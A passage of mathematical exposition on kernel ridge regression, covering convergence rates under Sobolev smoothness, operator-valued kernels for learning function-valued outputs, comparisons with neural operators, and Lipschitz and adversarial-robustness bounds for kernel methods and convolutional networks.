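To find the λ that best balances bias and variance, we need to know how fast N(λ) grows as λ shrinks. Suppose that tⱼ is of order j^(−b) for some b > 1. The eigenvalues exceed λ for about the first λ^(−1/b) directions, and N(λ) is of that order. Up to constants, the error is then at most

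R²λ^(2ν+1) + σ²λ^(−1/b)/n.

The two terms are equal when λ = (σ²/(R²n))^(1/(2ν+1+1/b)), and each then equals R² · (σ²/(R²n))^((2ν+1)/(2ν+1+1/b)). Blanchard and Mücke prove this rate for every ν > 0 that the filter's qualification allows.

These exponents are easier to interpret for Sobolev spaces, which measure smoothness by counting derivatives. A function has Sobolev smoothness s if its derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. For a periodic function made of waves with amplitudes cₖ, this means that the sum of |k|^(2s)|cₖ|² is finite, a condition that also defines smoothness when s is not a whole number. Many standard kernels, including the Matérn family, have a Sobolev space as their RKHS. The order p of this space must exceed d/2 for inputs with d coordinates, since otherwise its functions would not have well-defined values at single points.

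Take periodic functions and evenly distributed inputs. The eigenvectors are then waves, and a wave of frequency k has an eigenvalue of order k^(−2p). About kᵈ waves have frequency at most k, so the j-th eigenvalue is of order j^(−2p/d) and b = 2p/d. The source condition with exponent ν corresponds to smoothness s = p(1 + 2ν). Substituting both into the rate makes p cancel, and the mean squared error is of order

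n^(−2s/(2s+d)), with λ of order n^(−2p/(2s+d)).

With all constants set to one, a mean squared error of 0.01 requires n = 10^(2+d/s) training points. At that error, a typical prediction is off by 0.1.

| Smoothness s | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 2 | 316 | 3,160 | 10 million |
| 4 | 178 | 562 | 31,600 |
| 10 | 126 | 200 | 1,000 |

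The growth along each row comes from the effective dimension. With s = 2 and a kernel of order 2, the best λ for an error of 0.01 is also 0.01. The penalty then leaves about 0.01^(−1/4) = 3.16 directions free in one dimension and 0.01^(−3/4) = 31.6 in three, because higher-dimensional spaces contain more waves below any given frequency. In both cases KRR needs about 100 readings for each free direction.

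### Could another method do better?

The minimax rate for a class of problems is the rate of the smallest worst-case error any estimator can guarantee. Blanchard and Mücke prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound in n, the noise variance σ² and the radius R. KRR is therefore minimax optimal for these classes. No other method can have a better exponent for the whole class, though one might have a better constant.

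A rough count explains the limit. No method can reliably detect a change in f₀ along one direction from n noisy readings if the change has mean square σ²/n. If f₀ may or may not contain such a change along each of J directions, any estimator will be wrong about a fixed share of them, so its error is at least of order Jσ²/n. The source condition limits J, because a change of this size along the j-th direction adds (σ²/n)j^(b(2ν+1)) to a sum that cannot exceed R². With R = σ = 1, the largest J allowed in the Sobolev case is of order n^(d/(2s+d)). Dividing by n gives n^(−2s/(2s+d)), the rate of KRR. The best λ therefore lets KRR fit about as many directions as the data can resolve.

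This optimality holds only up to a certain smoothness. For prediction error, the theorem requires a qualification of at least ν + 1/2. Ridge regression has qualification 1, so the theorem covers it only up to ν = 1/2, or s = 2p. The bias formula shows that this limit applies to the method itself. Even if f₀ consists only of the smoothest direction e₁, the squared bias is about λ²a₁²/t₁, so it can't shrink faster than λ². Balancing λ² against the variance gives a rate of n^(−4p/(4p+d)) at best. With a kernel of order 1 in one dimension and s = 4, ridge regression needs 316 points for an error of 0.01, while gradient descent with early stopping needs 178. A kernel of order 2 would also let ridge regression match the faster rate, because it raises the limit to s = 4.

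### A truth outside the RKHS

Kernel regression is often misspecified, meaning that the true function f₀ does not belong to the RKHS. For example, a temperature profile with a jump lies outside every Sobolev space of order 1/2 or more, but a Sobolev space on the line is an RKHS only if its order is above 1/2.

The prediction error still shrinks under misspecification. The bias depends on f₀ only through tⱼaⱼ², its mean square along each direction, and these terms can have a finite sum even if Σ aⱼ² is infinite. For s below p, the squared bias is of order λ^(s/p), and balancing it against the variance again gives a rate of n^(−2s/(2s+d)). A function with a jump in one dimension has s just below 1/2, so the rate is about n^(−1/2) and an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 points.

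Proving this for real samples requires an additional condition. *Random Features for Operator-Valued Kernels* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2026) obtains minimax rates for true functions inside and outside the RKHS under a condition that in Sobolev terms is p < s + d/2. This condition holds exactly when the recommended λ stays above 1/n. For smaller λ, the sample version of T may no longer be close enough to the ideal one for the usual concentration argument.

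The kernel's order therefore does not have to equal the true function's smoothness s, but it should exceed d/2, be at least s/2 to avoid saturation, and stay below s + d/2. With s = 2 in three dimensions, any order between 1.5 and 3.5 gives the optimal rate. The Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth falls outside this range for every finite s. Its eigenvalues decay roughly like exp(−ck²) with the frequency k, where c depends on the bandwidth, so recovering a wave of even moderate frequency requires an extremely small λ. Analysts usually let the bandwidth depend on the data, which also changes the RKHS.

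As λ shrinks, the RKHS norm of the fitted function can grow like λ^(−(1−s/p)/2), whereas it would stay bounded if f₀ were in the RKHS. For the jump and a kernel of order 1, this is a factor of about 10 at λ = 0.0001, even though the average error keeps falling.

### When the output is a function

An operator surrogate returns a whole function, which we treat as a vector y in a Hilbert space Y. The kernel must now compare outputs as well as inputs. An operator-valued kernel K assigns to each pair of inputs a bounded operator K(x, x′) on Y. As Yang and Shi (2025), in *A Kernel-based Stochastic Approximation Framework for Nonlinear Operator Learning*, define it, K(x′, x) must be the adjoint of K(x, x′), and the sum of ⟨K(xᵢ, xⱼ)yⱼ, yᵢ⟩ over all pairs must never be negative. The reproducing property becomes

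⟨h(x), y⟩ = ⟨h, K(·, x)y⟩ for every y in Y.

Setting y = h(x) and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives ‖h(x)‖ ≤ κ‖h‖, where κ² now bounds the operator norm of K(x, x). The RKHS norm of h still bounds the size of its output at every input.

The simplest choice is K(x, x′) = k(x, x′)·Id, where k is an ordinary kernel and Id is the identity on Y. The solution formula for KRR then stays the same, except that the labels yᵢ and the coefficients αᵢ are functions. The matrix of kernel values needs to be factorised only once for all the outputs. However, each output point is regressed separately, so an observation at one point does not affect the prediction at its neighbour. Replacing Id with another positive operator couples the outputs, and Yang and Shi also treat kernels that do not split into an input part and an output part.

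With the simplest kernel, every h in the RKHS has the form h(x) = θφ(x), where θ is a linear operator from the feature space to Y. The penalty λ‖h‖² is λ times the sum of the squared singular values of θ. Ridge regression searches only among operators for which this sum is finite, called Hilbert–Schmidt operators. The square root of the sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Boundedness is a much weaker condition, since it requires only the largest singular value to be finite.

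The identity on an infinite-dimensional space is the standard example of the gap. Its singular values are all 1, so its operator norm is 1 but its Hilbert–Schmidt norm is infinite. An operator that moves a wave along a wire without damping it has the same singular values. The map from heat source to temperature in the rod, however, has singular values that fall quickly. Their squares sum to 1/90, so its Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 0.105, close to its operator norm of 0.101. Ridge regression therefore suits operators that smooth their input strongly, as many solution maps for steady diffusion do, but not those that preserve fine detail.

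### The non-compact inverse problem

Mollenhauer, Mücke and Sullivan (2024), in *Learning linear operators*, study the general problem behind this. They seek an operator θ that minimises the average of ‖Y − θX‖² for random vectors X and Y in Hilbert spaces. Nonlinear kernel regression is the case where X is the feature vector φ(x) of a random input. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θC = C_YX,

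where C is the covariance operator of X and C_YX is the cross-covariance of Y with X. The unknown is θ, so solving the equation means inverting the map that takes θ to θC.

This map is the compact operator T of ordinary regression when Y is one-dimensional, but it is not compact when Y is infinite-dimensional. Let e be an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue t > 0, and choose any output y. Consider the operator that sends e to y and everything perpendicular to e to zero. Composing this operator with C multiplies it by t. Since there are infinitely many independent choices of y, the eigenvalue t has an infinite-dimensional space of eigenvectors, which is impossible for a compact operator. Standard convergence proofs for kernel regression assumed compactness, so they could fail here.

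Mollenhauer and colleagues prove that the map from θ to θC has the same spectrum as C. Applying a spectral filter to this map is equivalent to applying the filter to C alone, so ridge regression gives

θ_λ = C_YX(C + λ)⁻¹.

The inverse still has norm at most 1/λ. A filter's bounds depend on the eigenvalues, not on how many eigenvectors share each one, so most of the scalar theory still applies. The paper describes predicting an infinite-dimensional output as "just as hard" as predicting a finite-dimensional one from the same input.

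Their convergence theorem assumes that θ = θ₀C^ν, where θ₀ has a Hilbert–Schmidt norm of at most R, and that the tails of X and Y are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For a filter with sufficient qualification and λ = n^(−1/(2ν+2)), the mean squared prediction error is, with high probability, of order

n^(−(2ν+1)/(2ν+2)).

With ν = 1/2 and constants set to one, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 1,000 examples. The rate used here is the same as the scalar rate when nothing is assumed about how fast the eigenvalues fall. Blanchard and Mücke's rate with b = 2 would require 316. Mollenhauer and colleagues expect fast eigenvalue decay to help with infinite-dimensional outputs too, but they leave the proof of faster rates and of minimax optimality to later work. The output dimension does not appear in the exponent, but it can still matter because R bounds a sum over all output directions.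 A problem with many rough outputs therefore has a large R or violates the assumption.

The identity violates this condition for every ν, so the theorem gives no rate for learning it. We can still compute the error of ridge regression with unlimited noiseless data. If Y = X, then C_YX = C, and θ_λ multiplies the j-th eigenvector of C by tⱼ/(tⱼ + λ). If tⱼ = 1/j², the mean squared error is about 0.79√λ, which is 0.079 at λ = 0.01 and 0.0079 at λ = 0.0001, compared with a total mean square of 1.64 for the input. The average error tends to zero as λ does, even though the identity lies outside the space that KRR searches.

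The error in operator norm, by contrast, is 1 for every λ > 0. At λ = 0.0001, θ_λ shrinks a unit-length input along the thousandth eigenvector to about 1 per cent of its length. Such inputs are rare under μ, so they hardly affect the average error. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm of θ_λ increases from 2.7 to 8.8 between the two values of λ and grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

### Kernel methods and neural operators

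An engineer cannot use these rates to choose between a kernel method and a neural operator, because the constants are unknown and there is no comparable theorem for the networks. In 2023, Batlle and colleagues compared the two experimentally. On the diffusion benchmark described earlier, the kernel method's error of 2.87 per cent lay between those of DeepONet and the FNO. A variant called POD-DeepONet, which takes its output basis from the main patterns in the training solutions, had the lowest error, at 2.32 per cent. The kernel method used a rational quadratic kernel, and standard software chose its parameters automatically. Across all the benchmarks, Batlle and colleagues report that kernel methods matched or beat the networks in most cases.

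That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers the standard network designs of the time. In a later one, *Kernel Methods for Learning Operators with Multiple Inputs and Outputs*, Weihs, Liao and colleagues consider families of related operators, such as the solution maps of one equation for many values of its physical parameters. On five families of differential equations, they report that kernel methods are competitive with or more accurate than neural operators and need less computation for training and prediction. They recommend kernels for problems with a moderate amount of data and prefer large pretrained networks when scale matters most. Both sets of experiments were run by people proposing the kernel method, and both measure average error on unperturbed inputs.

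Batlle and colleagues also prove that the largest error of their method over all input functions in a ball of the input RKHS tends to zero as the number of examples and the resolution of the measurements increase. This is stronger than convergence of the average error. The theorem assumes that the true operator has bounded derivatives of all orders on such balls and that the training inputs eventually fill the ball. Even placing training inputs at just two positions along each of 20 independent directions, in every combination, takes about a million examples, whereas the benchmark used 1,000 examples with 202 input coordinates. The good test scores must therefore depend partly on structure in the benchmark that the theorem does not use.

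Newer theory avoids this requirement by returning to averages over μ. Yang and Shi analyse a method that processes one example at a time. After seeing (xₜ, yₜ), it updates the current estimate hₜ to

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − ηₜK(·, xₜ)(hₜ(xₜ) − yₜ),

which adds a multiple of the kernel function at the new input to correct part of the residual there. The step size ηₜ decreases as a power of t if the stream of examples has no fixed end, or is a suitable constant if the total number is known in advance. It takes over the role of the penalty. Their error bounds cover general operator-valued kernels, including non-compact problems, and truths outside the RKHS. They also test the method on the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

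Yang and Shi describe their rates as dimension-free and conclude that learning nonlinear operators can overcome the curse of dimensionality within the classes they assume. However, a fixed source condition becomes harder to satisfy as the dimension grows. In the Sobolev setting, the kernel's order p must exceed d/2, and a source condition with ν = 1/2 requires s = 2p, so the true function must have more than d derivatives. The general rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) is then better than n^(−2/3) in every dimension, but a function of 202 coordinates would need more than 202 derivatives. Dimension-free rates are therefore consistent with the minimax rates in the table. For general Hilbert-space inputs, there may be no derivatives, and Mollenhauer and colleagues remark that the source condition then has no immediate interpretation as smoothness.

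Nguyen and Mücke bring the theory closer to both large data sets and neural operators. Standard KRR stores n² kernel values and takes of order n³ operations. Their method replaces the kernel with an average over M randomly drawn features,

K_M(x, x′) = (1/M) Σ ψ(x, ω_m) ⊗ ψ(x′, ω_m),

where each ω_m is a random parameter, ψ(x, ω_m) is an output vector and u ⊗ v denotes the operator that sends w to ⟨v, w⟩u. Ridge regression then takes of order nM² operations. To reach an error of order n^(−1/2), about √n·log n features are enough, for a broad range of spectral filters as well as ridge regression. For 10,000 examples this is about 920 features, ignoring constants, and it reduces the number of operations by a factor of more than 100.

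Kernel regression is connected to neural operators because a very wide two-layer network, trained by gradient descent, stays close to its linear approximation around the random starting weights. Training it is almost the same as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, with the network's neurons acting as the random features. Nguyen and Mücke split the network's error into the network's distance from this kernel method and the kernel method's own error. Their new rates concern the second part. A network that changes its features substantially during training is no longer close to the kernel method, so the rates are of little use for judging its accuracy.

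### From average error to largest error

Most of these guarantees bound the mean squared error over μ. If every prediction must be accurate, the largest error must be bounded too. The RKHS norm provides such a bound, because |f(x) − f₀(x)| is at most κ‖f − f₀‖ for every x. Blanchard and Mücke also prove rates for this norm, and the same λ achieves both. In the Sobolev case, the squared RKHS norm of the error is of order n^(−2(s−p)/(2s+d)). With s = 2, p = 1 and d = 1, 316 points give a mean squared error of 0.01 but a squared RKHS error of 0.1. If s = p, so that f₀ is only just smooth enough to be in the RKHS, the exponent is zero and the theorem does not guarantee convergence in this norm.

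The operator version has the same structure. Under the assumptions of Mollenhauer and colleagues, the squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm of the error is of order n^(−ν/(1+ν)), and this norm bounds the error at every input of unit length. With ν = 1/2, 1,000 examples reduce the average squared error to 0.01 and the squared Hilbert–Schmidt error to 0.1.

A sharper bound on the largest error combines the two kinds of information. Let ‖g‖_{L²} be the root mean square of a function g, and let ‖g‖_{H^s} be its Sobolev norm of order s, which includes its derivatives up to that order. If s > d/2, then

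max |g| ≤ C ‖g‖_{H^s}^(d/2s) ‖g‖_{L²}^(1−d/2s),

where C depends only on s, d and the domain. For periodic functions, the proof takes two applications of Cauchy–Schwarz. The value of g at any point is at most the sum of the amplitudes of its waves. About Fᵈ waves have frequency up to F, so their amplitudes add up to at most a constant times F^(d/2)‖g‖_{L²}. The amplitudes of the remaining waves add up to at most a constant times F^(d/2−s)‖g‖_{H^s}, because the Sobolev norm weights high frequencies heavily. Choosing F = (‖g‖_{H^s}/‖g‖_{L²})^(1/s) makes the two bounds equal, and both become the right-hand side of the inequality.

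Suppose the error g = f − f₀ has a root mean square of 0.1, and take s = 2 and C = 1. If the Sobolev norm of the error is 1, the largest error is at most 0.1^(3/4) ≈ 0.18 in one dimension and 0.1^(1/4) ≈ 0.56 in three. If the norm is 100, the bound is 0.56 in one dimension and 17.8 in three, which is too large to be useful for a function with values of order 1.

The inequality guarantees a small maximum error from a small average error only if the Sobolev norm stays bounded. Suppose the error is a smooth spike of height 1 and width w on a line. Its root mean square is of order √w, and its second-order Sobolev norm is of order w^(−3/2). For w = 0.0001, these are about 0.01 and one million. The maximum error is still 1, and the inequality gives a bound of order 1.

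For KRR, λ controls this norm. By the calculation at the start, noise contributes at most σ²N(λ)/(nλ) to the squared RKHS norm of the error. For a kernel of order 2 in one dimension, with 316 points and all constants equal to one, the best λ is 0.01. At that value the bound is 1, and the squared bias and the variance are 0.01 each. If λ is 0.0001 instead, the squared bias almost vanishes and the variance rises to 0.032, so the typical prediction error, which an average test score measures, increases only from 0.14 to 0.18. But the bound on the squared norm rises from 1 to 316, and the resulting bound on the largest error due to noise triples, from 0.18 to 0.56.

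## How far can a small change of input move a prediction?

The RKHS norm of a fitted function limits how steeply its predictions can change from one input to another, which the stability bounds for training data do not address. The reproducing property gives the limit in one line:

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, φ(x) − φ(x′)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ = ‖f‖D(x, x′).

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and D is the kernel distance. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, calls this classic result folklore.

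For a given pair of inputs, no better bound holds for all functions in the RKHS, because Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when f = φ(x) − φ(x′). The kernel distance D(x, x′) is therefore the most that a function of norm 1 can change between x and x′.

But engineers measure disturbances in metres, volts or grey levels, and two inputs that are close in those units may be far apart in kernel distance. A Lipschitz bound in these units requires a kernel that keeps such inputs close in kernel distance too.

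### Nonexpansive kernels

Van Waarde and Sepulchre call a kernel nonexpansive if D(x, x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. By their theorem, every function in the RKHS of such a kernel has its RKHS norm as a Lipschitz constant:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖‖x − x′‖.

The condition is also necessary. If D(x, x′) exceeded ‖x − x′‖ for some pair, the function φ(x) − φ(x′) would violate the inequality.

The theorem also holds for operator-valued kernels if D is replaced by the square root of the operator norm of K(x, x) − K(x, x′) − K(x′, x) + K(x′, x′). For the simplest choice, K(x, x′) = k(x, x′)·Id, this square root is the kernel distance of k. A surrogate that returns functions therefore has the same guarantee as one that returns numbers.

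For KRR the norm is easy to compute. Since f = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), expanding the inner product gives

‖f‖² = αᵀKα, where α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y.

For a fitted model, this formula gives a Lipschitz constant that holds at every input, including those far from the training data. The component of the labels along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue ρ is scaled by √ρ/(ρ + nλ) in the norm ‖f‖. This factor falls towards zero as λ grows, so an analyst who wants a Lipschitz constant of at most L can raise λ until ‖f‖ ≤ L. A companion paper, *Kernel-based models for system analysis* (2021), recommends stopping as soon as the norm reaches the target, because raising λ further reduces accuracy on the data.

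Van Waarde and Sepulchre test this on the current through a nerve cell's potassium channels, using data reconstructed from Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model. The input u is a voltage signal and the output y is the current. They want a monotone model, in which the change in current always has a non-negative inner product with the change in voltage. For any vectors a and b, ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a + b‖ holds exactly when ⟨a, b⟩ ≥ 0. The map from u to y is therefore monotone exactly when the map from u + y to u − y has Lipschitz constant 1. They fit this second map. With nλ = 4.441 × 10⁻⁴, its norm is 0.9903, just below the limit of 1, and the model reproduces the data well, with a small misfit at the larger voltages.

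### Which kernels qualify?

For the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth ℓ, the kernel distance D between two inputs a distance h apart satisfies D² = 2 − 2exp(−h²/ℓ²). Since 1 − e^(−t) ≤ t, D is at most √2·h/ℓ, so the kernel is nonexpansive if ℓ is at least √2. If ℓ is smaller, the condition fails for close inputs, because D/h approaches √2/ℓ as h shrinks. The threshold depends on the units, so changing from metres to kilometres can make a kernel fail the condition without changing any prediction. The Lipschitz constant √2‖f‖/ℓ is a more useful form of the result and holds for every bandwidth.

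The bandwidth affects the bound for moved test inputs both directly and through ‖f‖, but it doesn't appear in the bound for label errors. Widening the bandwidth may therefore not flatten the fit, because f may need a larger norm to fit the same labels with a smoother kernel.

The plain exponential kernel exp(−h), which most of the literature calls the Laplacian kernel, behaves differently. Here D² = 2 − 2exp(−h), which is close to 2h for small h, so D shrinks only like √(2h). Fiedler proves a general version of this. Suppose that moving one argument of the kernel by h changes its value by at most Lh. Then

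D² = [k(x, x) − k(x′, x)] + [k(x′, x′) − k(x, x′)] ≤ 2Lh,

and hence |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √(2L)‖f‖√h. A Lipschitz kernel guarantees only this square-root bound for the functions in its RKHS. For the exponential kernel L = 1, so a step of 0.0001 may change a function of norm 1 by 0.014, which is 141 times the step. The stable spline kernel exp(−β max(u, v)), which engineers use to identify linear systems, fails to be nonexpansive for the same reason, as *Kernel-based models for system analysis* shows.

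A KRR fit with the exponential kernel still has a finite Lipschitz constant. The fit is a sum of n terms αᵢexp(−‖x − xᵢ‖), so its slope is at most Σ|αᵢ|, but the RKHS norm does not control that sum. The lack of a norm-based bound therefore does not imply that such fits are fragile in practice.

Van Waarde and Sepulchre also list a "scaled Laplacian" kernel, (1 + h)exp(−h). Despite the name, it differs from the plain exponential kernel, because the factor 1 + h removes the kink at h = 0. For this kernel, D² = 2 − 2(1 + h)exp(−h), which is zero at h = 0 and has derivative 2h·exp(−h) ≤ 2h. Therefore D² ≤ h², and the kernel is nonexpansive.

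The quadratic kernel ⟨u, v⟩² has no global Lipschitz bound. In one dimension its kernel distance is |u² − v²| = |u + v||u − v|, which grows with the size of the inputs. If the inputs have length at most R, then 2R‖f‖ is a Lipschitz constant for f.

| Kernel | D for h = 0.01 | D for h = 0.0001 | Lipschitz constant from the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ = √2 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | ‖f‖ |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.0014 | 14.1‖f‖ |
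| (1 + h)exp(−h) | 0.010 | 0.0001 | ‖f‖ |
| exp(−h) | 0.141 | 0.0141 | none |
| Quadratic, inputs near 1 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | none globally |
| Quadratic, inputs near 100 | 2.0 | 0.02 | none globally |

When a kernel's RKHS is a Sobolev space of order p over d input coordinates, all functions in it have bounded slopes if and only if p > d/2 + 1. The scaled Laplacian, of order (d + 3)/2, meets this condition, but the plain exponential, of order (d + 1)/2, does not. For a true function with s = 2 in three dimensions, orders between 1.5 and 3.5 give the best rate, but only those above 2.5 give a Lipschitz guarantee. At those higher orders, the true function may lie outside the RKHS. It may even have unbounded slopes, in which case the fit's Lipschitz constant has to grow as the fit becomes more accurate.

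### Two close inputs with opposite labels

Take two inputs 0.1 apart, with labels −1 and +1, and the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), which is a Gaussian with bandwidth √2. The kernel value between the inputs is exp(−0.005) ≈ 0.995. The label vector (−1, 1) is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1 − 0.995 ≈ 0.005, so α = y/(0.005 + 2λ) and

‖f‖ = √(αᵀKα) ≈ 0.1/(0.005 + 2λ).

Exact fitting (λ = 0) gives a norm of 20.0. The function rises by 2 over a distance of 0.1, an average slope of 20, so the bound is almost tight. With λ = 0.05 (nλ = 0.1), the norm falls to 0.95. The fitted values shrink to about −0.05 and +0.05, a rise of 0.095 over the same distance, so the bound is again almost tight.

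| λ | Fitted values | RKHS norm | Steepest slope | Largest norm for any labels in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ∓0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 0.005 | ∓0.33 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.0005 | ∓0.83 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 22.4 |
| 0 | ∓1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | no limit |

The last column is the general bound 1/(2√λ).

The example shows how regularisation increases bias to gain stability. If the labels are correct, the fit with λ = 0.05 is wrong by 0.95 at both inputs. No other method could do better at this level of stability, because a function with Lipschitz constant L rises by at most 0.1L between the inputs and must miss one of the labels by at least 1 − 0.05L. For L = 0.95 this bound is 0.95, the same as the error of KRR. If the two labels differ only because of noise, removing the difference improves the fit. KRR keeps 95 per cent of the labels' mean, because the penalty is small compared with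 the eigenvalue of 1.995 along (1, 1).

The plain exponential kernel fits the same two labels exactly with a norm of only 4.6, but the slope between the inputs is still 20. A small norm is therefore a poor guide to slopes when the kernel is not Lipschitz-friendly in the sense of the table above. The square-root bound does hold, since it limits the change to √2 × 4.6 × √0.1 ≈ 2.05 and the actual change is 2.

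### What the bound is worth against an attack

If the kernel is nonexpansive, an attacker who moves the input by a Euclidean distance of at most r can change the prediction by at most r‖f‖. This bound holds for any attack method, but it can be too loose to be useful.

One cause is that the norm grows as λ falls. For labels between −M and M, the norm is at most M/(2√λ), a bound that grows tenfold each time λ falls a hundredfold. The norm can grow without limit if f₀ lies outside the RKHS or if λ is too small for the noise. Fitting noisy labels exactly is the extreme case of too small a λ.

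The number of input coordinates also matters, because attacks on images usually have a budget for each pixel. A common choice is 8/255, or eight grey levels when brightness runs from 0 to 1. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, and moving each by the full amount gives a Euclidean distance of

r = √784 × 8/255 = 28 × 8/255 ≈ 0.88.

A function of norm 1 can then change by 0.88, even though no pixel changes by more than 0.031. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a prediction that is normally near −1 or +1, the prediction's Lipschitz constant must be below 1.14 to guarantee that no such attack changes the class. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three values each, r is 12.2 and the limit falls to 0.082.

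This conversion is exact only for some functions. If f is linear with slope gᵢ in pixel i, the attacker can change f by up to 8/255 times Σ|gᵢ|, whereas the Euclidean bound is 28 × 8/255 times √(Σgᵢ²). The two are equal when all slopes have the same magnitude. If f depends on a single pixel, the Euclidean bound is 28 times too large.

For operators, converting a pointwise bound ε on the disturbance into a bound r on its length depends on how we measure the length of an input function. If we take the square root of the sum of squares over grid points, r grows with the square root of the number of points, even though the disturbance is the same function on every grid. With the integral norm on a unit interval, a disturbance that never exceeds ε in size has length at most ε on any grid.

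A Lipschitz constant also bounds the slope over the whole input space, so it may be far larger than the slope where a model is used. On the road with ten weather stations a kilometre apart, suppose every station reads 10 degrees and the bandwidth is again 10 metres. Each coefficient is 9.09, and the stations hardly interact, so ‖f‖² = 10 × 9.09² and ‖f‖ = 28.7. The Lipschitz constant √2‖f‖/ℓ is 4.1 degrees per metre. The steepest slope of the fitted function, about 7 metres from each station, is only 0.78, and the slope near the depots halfway between stations is practically zero. With 1,000 stations and the same nλ, the Lipschitz constant would be ten times larger but the actual slopes would not change.

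A local bound can use the slope at the point in question. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the second derivative of the Gaussian kernel's feature vector gives |f″| ≤ √12‖f‖/ℓ² in one dimension, and hence

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |f′(x)|h + √3‖f‖h²/ℓ².

At a depot, where f′ is nearly zero, this limits the effect of a one-metre move to 0.5 degrees instead of 4.1. For moves longer than about 8 metres, the global bound is tighter.

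### Convolutional networks in an RKHS

Most image classifiers are not kernel regressions, but *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) shows that some of them still belong to an RKHS, so the same inequality applies. In each of several layers, a convolutional network applies a set of small filters to every patch of its input, passes the results through a nonlinear activation function and averages neighbouring values (pooling).

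Bietti and Mairal build a kernel with the same structure. Each layer of its feature map cuts the image into overlapping patches, maps each patch to a feature vector and then pools these vectors. One possible kernel for two patches z and z′ is ‖z‖‖z′‖exp(cos θ − 1), where θ is the angle between them. For patches of length 1, this is the Gaussian kernel of the two-point example. With suitable scaling, cutting out patches preserves lengths, and neither mapping the patches to feature vectors nor pooling increases distances. The complete feature map is therefore nonexpansive, so the RKHS norm of each function in the space is a Lipschitz constant for that function.

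To find out which networks belong to the space, they expand the activation function as a power series Σ aⱼtʲ and the kernel's function of cos θ as Σ bⱼtʲ. A single neuron with filter w then has a squared norm of at most C(‖w‖²), where

C(v) = Σ (aⱼ²/bⱼ)vʲ.

This sum is finite only if the coefficients aⱼ shrink quickly enough, which requires a smooth activation. The most common activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns t for positive t and zero otherwise. Its kink at zero excludes it from the space, but smooth approximations to it qualify. The neurons must also rescale their output by the length of the patch, which ReLU networks without constant terms do automatically.

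Applying the same step layer by layer bounds the norm of a whole network with filters W₁, …, Wₙ and output weights w:

‖f‖² ≤ ‖w‖² C(‖Wₙ‖² C(… ‖W₂‖² C(‖W₁‖²) …)).

Here ‖W₁‖ is a Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and the norms of the later layers are based on operator norms. For the activation exp(t − 1) and the kernel above, C(v) = exp(v − 1). If every layer and the output weights have norm 1, then ‖f‖ ≤ 1 at any depth. If two layers have norm 2, the inner value of C is exp(3) ≈ 20, the outer value is exp(79), and the bound on ‖f‖ is about 10¹⁷. With the same kernel, a linear activation gives C(v) = e·v and a bound of about 11. The estimate is therefore informative only for networks with small weights or nearly linear activations.

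For ReLU networks, Bietti and Mairal use the product of the layers' operator norms instead. Since ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, this product bounds the effect of a changed input without any RKHS. But the kernel distance handles small deformations better than Euclidean distance does. Shifting a thin pen stroke by its own width moves the image far in Euclidean distance, though a reader would hardly notice. Bietti and Mairal bound the kernel distance between an image and a smoothly deformed copy by a multiple of the size of the deformation. The part of this bound due to a plain shift is inversely proportional to the width of the last pooling step, so networks with a small RKHS norm are also stable to shifts.

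They warn that the true norm may be well below their upper bound, and that ordinary training does little to control the norm. They take the success of adversarial examples as a sign that trained networks have large norms.

In follow-up work, *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018) study how tightly they can bound the norm ‖f‖ from above and below, since they cannot compute it. Any change f(x + δ) − f(x) caused by a step δ of length at most 1 is a lower bound on ‖f‖, so every attack of that size gives one. The layers' operator norms give an upper bound. They trained an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with several kinds of regularisation, and compared the strongest attack they found on 1,000 training images with the product of the operator norms.

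Adversarial training fits the network to images that an attack has already altered. As the attacks used in training became stronger, the lower bound fell and the product rose. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the network learns to separate a small ball around each training image from its neighbours, which may take a more complex function than separating the images alone. Such a network may be stable only near its training data, though this was enough to protect many test images. When they penalised the lower bound directly, it stayed closer to the product. Limiting the operator norms alone did not produce robust networks, but combining that limit with adversarial training helped.

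The gap between the bounds may arise because the product greatly overstates the norm, or because the attacks, which started only from training images, missed steep regions elsewhere. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The networks also used ordinary ReLU activations, so the RKHS theory applies only to smooth approximations of them.

Whether the theory can certify a network depends on the size of the gap between the lower and upper bounds on its norm. For labels of −1 and +1, an example's margin is its label times the prediction, which is positive when the classification is correct. Bietti and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of fresh inputs that an attack of radius r can push into the wrong class is at most the share of training examples with a margin below m + 2r‖f‖, plus a term of order ‖f‖/(m√n). Here m is any positive number. Suppose r = 0.1 and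 the norm is known only to lie between 1 and 100. If the norm is 1, the training examples need margins of m + 0.2, which predictions near −1 and +1 can provide. But a certificate has to use the upper bound of 100, which requires margins of more than 20.

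## How accurate can regression remain when test inputs are attacked?

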